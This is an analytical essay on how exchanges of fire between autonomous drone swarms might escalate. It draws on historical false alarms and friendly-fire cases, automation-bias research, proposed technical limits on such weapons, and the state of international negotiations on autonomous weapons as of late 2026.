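On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction instead. According to Scharre, Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he suspected an error in the computer system, which was new. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight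 reflecting off clouds for missile launches, almost the same error as in the glint scene.

The American alarm came on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Data from a training tape had got into the live warning computers. According to *Machine Failing*, an article on military software in the Texas National Security Review, a circuit in a ground station failed briefly at the same time, and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine less. Officers checked the data coming directly from the warning satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

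The NORAD officers could check their alarm against a second set of instruments, and Petrov could check his against his idea of what a real attack would look like. In both cases, nothing had exploded yet. Once two swarms were exchanging real fire, a supervisor could stop them only by accepting losses, which neither Petrov nor the NORAD officers had to do.

Petrov also had less power than the popular story suggests. He could not launch anything, and Scharre considers it unclear what his superiors would have done with a report of an attack. They might have believed it, because some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack during that year's war scare. They might also have wondered, as he did, why there were only five missiles. If so, the Soviet system was safer than it looks, because several people in turn could have stopped a mistake, whereas a swarm would probably have one supervisor.

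No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear war, so a historian who collects nuclear false alarms will find that people stopped every one from escalating. This would be true whether those people were highly reliable or just lucky.

### Would a military use a weapon it could not control?

Restraint can also begin years earlier, when armed forces decide what to buy. *When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019), as summarised in *Article Review 137* (Grauer, 2020), describes two competing fears that officers might have about autonomous weapons. They are uneasy about weapons that nobody has proved reliable, but they also worry about what their rivals are building. If the second fear is stronger, an arms race could follow. In a crisis, fast weapons might tempt a government to strike first, but doubts about its own weapons, and about how the other side's are programmed to respond, might deter it.

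Horowitz made the argument from self-interest more strongly in 2026. He argues that a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work, and that militaries want full control, above all over weapons that can cause mass destruction. Difficulty proving that AI systems are safe has been a major obstacle to their use in the American armed forces. In 2016, when the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he planned to have a crew on board and liked "the man in the loop". Horowitz admits that Russia's uncrewed nuclear torpedo is a large exception.

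This is a good reason to expect armies to avoid weapons that might turn on their own troops, but a weaker reason to expect them to avoid runaway exchanges. A swarm that accurately fires two shots for every one it receives could pass all of its owner's tests, and the owner could be right to trust it. The danger of a runaway exchange appears only when the swarm meets the enemy's swarm, and nobody can test that beforehand.

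Armies also use weapons they know are faulty. The American Patriot air-defence system has a device meant to recognise friendly aircraft by a radio signal. The device had performed badly in many training exercises before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a Pentagon advisory group later said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who tested an early Patriot control panel and found that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army gave soldiers the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settle the design years in advance, and soldiers first try the system near the end, when changes cost too much.

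An army is more willing to use a weapon it distrusts when it is losing a war. Suppose a new autonomous swarm has a 5 percent chance of getting out of control and doing 100 points of harm, an expected loss of 5 points. If the swarm would only improve peacetime patrols by 1 point, the army should leave it in storage. But if the army is about to lose a province worth 40 points, and the swarm would give it a one in four chance of holding on, the expected gain is 10 points. The army should then use the swarm, even though it trusts it no more than before. Horowitz accepts that a military afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike would have more reason to automate its warning systems, though he thinks the known flaws of such software make this unlikely in practice.

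The officers may not make the final decision. Horowitz notes that military reluctance could conflict with a government's wish to adopt AI faster. Hegseth's demand for speed looks like an example.

### The Patriot in Iraq

Air defence is a fairer test of human supervision than nuclear warning, because human failures in air defence lead to inquiries instead of nuclear war. The Patriot missile system failed several times within two weeks.

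On 23 March 2003 (Scharre gives the 24th), a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet and classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The device for recognising friendly aircraft also failed. The system was in a mode that required human approval to fire, so the crew could still have saved the plane, and they had about a minute to decide. The operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot, which killed both men aboard. An Army investigation later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

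On 25 March another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery's radar, but nobody died. A machine's mistake started this exchange between two forces on the same side, and a human responded. It ended after one round because the battery did not shoot back.

After the Tornado's loss, the Army had ordered Patriot units to stay on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready" in case he needed to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, in which "ready" let it attack any threat on the screen, and the operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never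 established why the missile homed in on that plane.

The second shootdown therefore happened while a precaution against repeating the first was in place. Standby kept the weapon from firing only until someone switched it out of that mode. An operator who did so thought he was preparing to decide whether to fire, but the switch itself allowed the weapon to fire.

Scharre reports that the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. *Machine Failing* gives 3 in 12 because it also counts the F-16. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of 60 batteries, so the system had perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a threat. It almost never fired at one, but nearly one in five of its engagements was still a mistake because there were few real targets. In a standoff before a war, there might be no real targets, and every alarm would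 be false. A supervisor who kept this in mind would refuse every request to fire, which would make the swarm useless against the surprise attack it was meant to stop.

People did limit the damage. After each shootdown, crews could see that something was wrong and stop firing. Scharre thinks a Patriot with nobody able to stop it could have shot down many more friendly planes, since the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown would probably have recurred. This ability to stop after a mistake matters more for ending a runaway exchange than never making one. But the Army had more than a week between the two shootdowns to change its procedures, and apart from the F-16, nobody was shooting back at the Patriots.

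### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having accurate data. The warship was in the Strait of Hormuz to investigate reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically and helped to classify them. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

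Aegis had correctly recorded the plane climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship like an attacker. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

Investigators for the Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error. They thought the crew expected an Iranian attack and had unconsciously interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To work that out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had asked for a rise-and-fall indicator in the 1970s without success.

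According to one reconstruction, the computer also gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to an American plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the American plane, which was descending. On this account, people who relied on the computer were misled even though it worked as designed.

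In this case the false alarm came from the person in the loop. A program that checked the altitude readings itself might not have fired, although it could have made some other mistake. Horowitz argues more generally that tired, angry or undertrained people make errors that cost lives, and that software might prevent some of these errors. So putting a person between the sensor and the missile does not always reduce the chance of a mistaken first shot.

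### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Accidents show that automation bias can kill, but not how common it is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which the aircraft's markings were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

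After most answers, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

People changed their first answer 23 percent of the time. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted that answer about half the time. If people changed their answers only when it did, they gave way in nearly half of those cases. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points, so people hardly adjusted for how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. The rate was about 3 points higher in harder rounds. People who had done well during practice were slightly less likely to change their minds.

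Knowing a little about AI seems to have made people more willing to rely on it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19 percent among people least familiar with AI, 29 percent among those with middling familiarity, and 22 percent among the most familiar. On a broader measure that also included knowledge and experience, the chance went from 20 to 25 to 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as people with a little knowledge overestimating how well they understand a subject. If that also holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave operators trusting AI more than if they had taken no course.

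But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, the average participant got 2.65 pictures out of five right, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the planes apart has little reason to stick to a first answer. The main results also combine good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on the adviser, not how often this led them to a wrong answer.

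The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice partly on the grounds that fairly junior personnel do the job of identifying planes with a computer's help, and they see no reason to think such personnel would behave differently. Trained crews would at least recognise more aircraft, which should make them less dependent on advice. But the Patriot crews were trained and still believed the computer.

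In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared cases from Tesla's driver-assistance software, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and Army and Navy air defence. They found that automation bias can cause otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can reduce it.

Better software could make people less likely to question a false alarm. Petrov doubted his computer partly because it was new. An officer whose system had not raised a false alarm in twenty years would have much less reason to doubt it, and Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might leave the judgment to the machine. Such a system might also deserve less trust than its record suggests, because no one has data from real nuclear attacks and its designers would have to train it on simulated ones.

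### What a supervisor needs

Under Scharre's test for control over an autonomous system, the operator must be able to predict what the system will do, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does something else. Someone watching a swarm therefore needs time, understanding, authority and a working link to the weapon.

The time people have to intervene depends on how fast the exchange grows, and at one round a second it can grow several hundredfold in a minute. The decision that killed the Tornado's crew took about a minute, and the crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, but each decision concerned a single aircraft. Someone supervising a hundred drones would have to work out which were shooting, at what, and who had started it. Horowitz adds that time pressure pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgments, which are the most likely to follow whatever suggestion is on the screen.

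To understand what is happening, a supervisor needs some evidence that doesn't come from the machine. A supervisor who sees only the software's conclusion, "incoming fire, 98 percent certain", has no basis for disagreeing. The NORAD officers could look at the satellite and radar data themselves. The supervisor also has to know what the weapon will do next, which the Patriot operator didn't know when he switched his battery to "ready".

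A supervisor can have a button to press and still lack real authority. Petrov had to depart from his instructions in order to report a malfunction. A supervisor who refuses to fire and turns out to be wrong may lose the swarm and take the blame. If he approves a mistaken shot, he can say that he followed the computer's recommendation. Unless his superiors have made clear that they will accept some mistaken refusals, he has good reason to follow the software.

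The communication link is the part of human supervision that an enemy can attack directly. Armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming cuts the connection to a pilot, and the same jamming would cut the connection to a supervisor. An order to stop would then never reach the swarm, even if the supervisor had plenty of time, full authority and a perfect understanding of the situation.

A supervisor needs all four of these to stop an exchange. If each is in place 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four are in place only 41 percent of the time. If each swarm fires only in response to the other, stopping either one ends the exchange, so having a supervisor on each side improves the odds. With the same numbers, at least one of the two could stop it 65 percent of the time if their failures were independent. They probably would not be, since both supervisors would face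 the same speed and the same jamming. Each would also have a reason to wait for the other, because the first to stop would keep their own drones from answering shots already on their way.

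## Limits built into weapons and agreed between states

If its designers build in limits, software can break off an exchange as quickly as it can start one, without waiting for a supervisor or a radio signal. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, proposes such limits. States would restrict which types of target a weapon can attack, where and for how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make on its own. They would also ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time or has a mechanism to disable or destroy itself. These limits are mainly meant to protect civilians, but they would also affect a contest between two machines.

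### Caps on the response

Suppose swarms A and B each fire two shots for every one they receive, but A never fires more than ten at once. When the exchange reaches that size, A fires ten, B answers with twenty, and this repeats without growing or ending. A limit on the total number of shots works better. If A can fire only 20 shots before a person has to authorise more, B receives at most 20 and returns at most 40.

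A's limit ends the exchange even if B has none, as long as B fires only in reply. But the limit also makes A more vulnerable to a deliberate attack. An enemy who learns it can send enough cheap decoys to draw all 20 shots before the real attack. Keeping the limit secret makes this harder, but a secret limit can't reassure the other side.

The limit also has to cover the whole swarm. A hundred drones that can each fire five shots can fire a total of 500. To enforce a smaller total, the drones need to either keep a common count while the enemy jams their radios or start with a fixed share of the permitted shots. With fixed shares, some drones will run out while others still have shots left.

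### Limits of area and time

If a swarm can fire only at targets inside a fixed area, its opponent can end the exchange by leaving that area. Two such swarms, A and B, are safer if there is a gap between their areas. When one of B's drones strays across the gap, A may shoot it down, but B's software can't fire back because A's drones are outside B's permitted area. If only A has this limit, an enemy with longer-range weapons can fire from outside A's area without drawing an automatic reply.

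A time limit mainly reduces the chance of a mistaken first shot. Suppose a swarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of mistaking something harmless for an attack. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is 63 percent if the swarm is armed for 1,000 hours, but about 5 percent if it is armed for only 50. An army gets this benefit whatever its rival does. However, an enemy may wait to attack until the swarm is disarmed, and a commander whose permission to fire is about to expire has a reason to fire before it does.

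Once the shooting starts, a time limit must be very short to help. At one round a second and a loop gain of 1.1, both sides could use up their ammunition long before a ten-minute permission expired.

### Delays before return fire

A delay on one side slows the whole exchange, because each round includes both sides' response times. Suppose each swarm takes half a second to reply and the loop gain is 1.1. In the minute a person might need to react, the exchange grows about 300-fold. If A alone waits 30 seconds before each reply, only about two rounds take place in that minute, and the exchange grows by about a fifth.

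A may lose its drones while it waits. It can reduce this risk by shooting at incoming missiles immediately and delaying only its fire at whatever launched them, but B's software would have to recognise A's interceptors as defensive. A also can't separate missile from launcher when the attacker is a drone that rams its target, because the drone is both.

### Self-deactivation and recall

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol already requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to deactivate themselves. At least 90 percent must self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A drone could similarly disarm itself after a set time or when it left a set area. If the mechanism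 were separate from the main software, it would still work when that software failed, but disarming would leave the drone defenceless, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

A recall link lets a person end the exchange earlier. If the swarm fights until it receives an order to stop, nobody can recall it while the enemy is jamming the radio. The swarm can instead be designed to fight only while it keeps receiving permission, so that jamming makes it stop. An army at war is unlikely to accept a weapon that the enemy can switch off this way, but the design is more attractive in a tense peace, when a mistaken shot may be a bigger danger than a lost drone.

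As a compromise, a swarm that loses contact could fly home and shoot only at missiles coming towards it. Any recall link needs protection against forged orders, and its transmissions may reveal where the drones are.

Recalling one swarm ends an exchange of fire if the other swarm fires only in reply. Like the other limits, however, a recall leaves the side that orders it more exposed to an enemy who means to attack. Each government may therefore want its rival to accept limits first, which gives both a reason to negotiate.

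### Agreements that need no ban

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline between governments is far too slow to stop two swarms that exchange fire every second. It could help afterwards, when each government has to decide whether the other attacked on purpose. A message that a swarm malfunctioned is more convincing if the sender also grounds its other swarms. But a hotline only helps if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

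Keeping forces apart gives people time before the first shot. The gap needed is the two sides' closing speed multiplied by the time people need. Two swarms flying towards each other at 100 kilometres an hour each close a ten-kilometre gap in three minutes. A missile travelling one kilometre a second covers 180 kilometres in that time, so a gap that works for slow drones may be useless against faster weapons. One side can create a gap by pulling back alone, but only if the other does not follow. States can check an agreed gap with radar and satellites, without inspecting software.

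Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement between the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between swarms and to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They thought no country with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of military capability. That is plausible for a complete ban on encounters, but a ten-kilometre gap along a quiet border would reduce capability much less. A gap around a disputed island would be harder to agree on, because each side may see withdrawal as giving up its claim.

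Horowitz and Scharre proposed an autonomous-incidents agreement in 2021, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s the two navies had often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The 1972 agreement required ships to stay clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also provided for warning signals and yearly meetings to discuss incidents. It did not limit the number of ships in either navy or the weapons they could carry. An agreement for autonomous systems would similarly set rules for how the systems behave when they meet.

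Software could follow such rules more consistently than a captain who loses his temper. But the 1972 agreement set no fixed minimum distance and left captains to judge how close was too close. Programmers need a number, or at least a test that a computer can apply. If the number is public, an opponent can exploit it. For example, if an uncrewed boat always turns away at 500 metres, a few cheap boats could drive it out of a strait.

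The two navies also had a strong reason to keep their agreement, because a collision could kill sailors on both sides. Since a collision between drones costs only money, governments may care less about preventing one, but they may also be less inclined to retaliate.

### The case for a treaty, and the case against

Altmann and Sauer want a binding treaty that keeps decisions to kill in human hands. They argue that it could forbid a military practice without forbidding the technology, as states did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers but not other lasers. They think a temporary halt would be too easy to break because civilian companies develop much of the same technology. A voluntary code of conduct might improve compliance with the laws of war, but they think it would do nothing about escalation.

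A treaty could free two governments from a race that neither wants. In the earlier example of countries choosing whether to delegate, each gained 3 points by delegating, whatever the other did. Suppose both have promised to keep human approval, and A secretly breaks the promise. If nobody notices, A gets 3 instead of 0. If B notices and delegates too, A gets -3. With a probability $p$ that B finds out, A can expect

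$$3(1-p)-3p = 3-6p.$$

A does better by keeping the promise only if $p$, the chance of discovery, is above one half. If that chance were only 10 percent, keeping the promise would be better only if A lost more than 27 points when caught, so B's matching response would have to be backed by sanctions or some other penalty.

Russia opposes new rules on autonomous weapons. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, already applies in full. He saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, said the weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how to keep human control. Austria's delegate replied that leaving this to each state risked many different interpretations of the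 law.

There are also practical objections. An army that keeps its promise to require human approval may lose drones to jamming, while a rival that cheats does not. That approval can also become a formality, as when the Patriot crew accepted its computer's mistaken classification of a British jet.

Even a strict treaty might not prevent the exchange in the glint scene. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Military drones would presumably count too, so two swarms of them could shoot at each other without breaking either rule.

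The July 2026 draft the ICRC was commenting on also prohibited use when nobody could anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the law requires. A supporter could argue that this covers swarms whose interaction nobody has tested, but humanitarian law mainly regulates who and what an attack may harm, and two swarms fighting over an empty sea might harm no civilians. The law also applies to armed conflict, whereas the first mistaken shot in the glint scene comes while the two countries are still at peace.

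### Verification

Cold War inspectors could count missiles and their launchers, but Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely controlled one, because autonomy may be little more than a checkbox on an operator's screen. States also guard their software closely. According to the United Nations transcript of the 4 September session in Geneva, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the expert group's 2026 report should require it to share source code or training data.

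The group's definition helps a little. The group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. So a government can't avoid it by saying that it plans to use an autonomous drone only under remote control. But a software update could give an ordinary drone the same capability overnight.

The chair also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group chosen by military personnel. The definition covers a weapon told to attack any tank it finds, but it may not cover one sent against a particular formation that an officer has picked out. A commander could try to use this exception by naming the whole opposing swarm as his target, even though his software would still choose which drones to shoot and when.

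Altmann and Sauer propose investigating suspected breaches after the event. Under a treaty requiring human control, every relevant weapon would have a "glass box", a secure recorder for the sensor and control data that pass between the weapon and its operators. If a country suspected an illegal attack, it could ask for the records. The accused government would give the encrypted records to an international organisation, which would examine whether a person had made the decision to attack.

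If one operator approved 400 attacks in two seconds, according to the records, the approvals must have been automatic or meaningless, because nobody can examine 400 targets that quickly. If the records contain a single approval 40 seconds after the target appeared, a person may have made the decision. Investigators could check the recorded times against the explosions that the other side's sensors detected.

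A government might rewrite the records before handing them over. Altmann and Sauer suggest that blockchain, a type of database that is hard to alter unnoticed, could help. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. If the government regularly deposited the latest code with the international organisation, it could not later replace the whole chain without the organisation noticing.

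This protects the data only after the box has recorded them. A program could send the box fake approvals, spaced a realistic 40 seconds apart, and the box would preserve them. It would also be hard to tell from the records whether a real operator understood the target or just pressed the button. Many attack drones blow up, so the recorder would have to survive the explosion or transmit its data first, which jamming may prevent. A government could say the records were lost, or refuse to reveal them because they would help an enemy learn how the government's swarm fights.

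Even honest records would arrive too late to stop an exchange of fire. They might still prevent the next one by showing that a shot was accidental, or discourage cheating by making it more likely to be discovered. They would be most useful if both sides kept them, since investigators could then compare two accounts of the same fight.

Some signs of autonomy are physical, such as the missing antennas on the Russian drones found in Ukraine. A unit with 500 drones and three operators probably does not plan to approve each attack individually. Neither sign proves a breach, but both could help other governments decide when to ask for records.

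### Where the rules stood in December 2026

No treaty specifically governed autonomous weapons in December 2026. On 4 September the expert group had agreed on a definition and a set of possible rules, with the consent of all 128 CCW states, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The text was not binding and was meant as the basis for a future instrument. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it allowed autonomous self-protection within limits a person had authorised beforehand. That reading could cover much of the return fire in the glint scene.

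Most governments wanted to go further. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, reported that 156 states supported a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution calling for work on the text "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution, and the ICRC counted 163 states behind its call to negotiate. Such resolutions show how much support a treaty has, but they can't oblige any state to negotiate one.

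The CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not open the negotiations that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

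The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The CCW decides by consensus, so either country could block an agreement there. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use in general, but it would not bind the countries whose swarms are most likely to fight each other.

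American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each attack.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised defences against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive binds only American forces, and a later administration can rewrite it without consulting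 any other country.

The clearest commitment between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement included no way to verify compliance and did not cover conventional swarms, even ones that could threaten nuclear forces.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. After a clash between swarms, such a channel could help prevent retaliation if it reached officials who could ground their forces. The officials would still need to know what had happened, and it might take hours to work out from drone records which side fired first.
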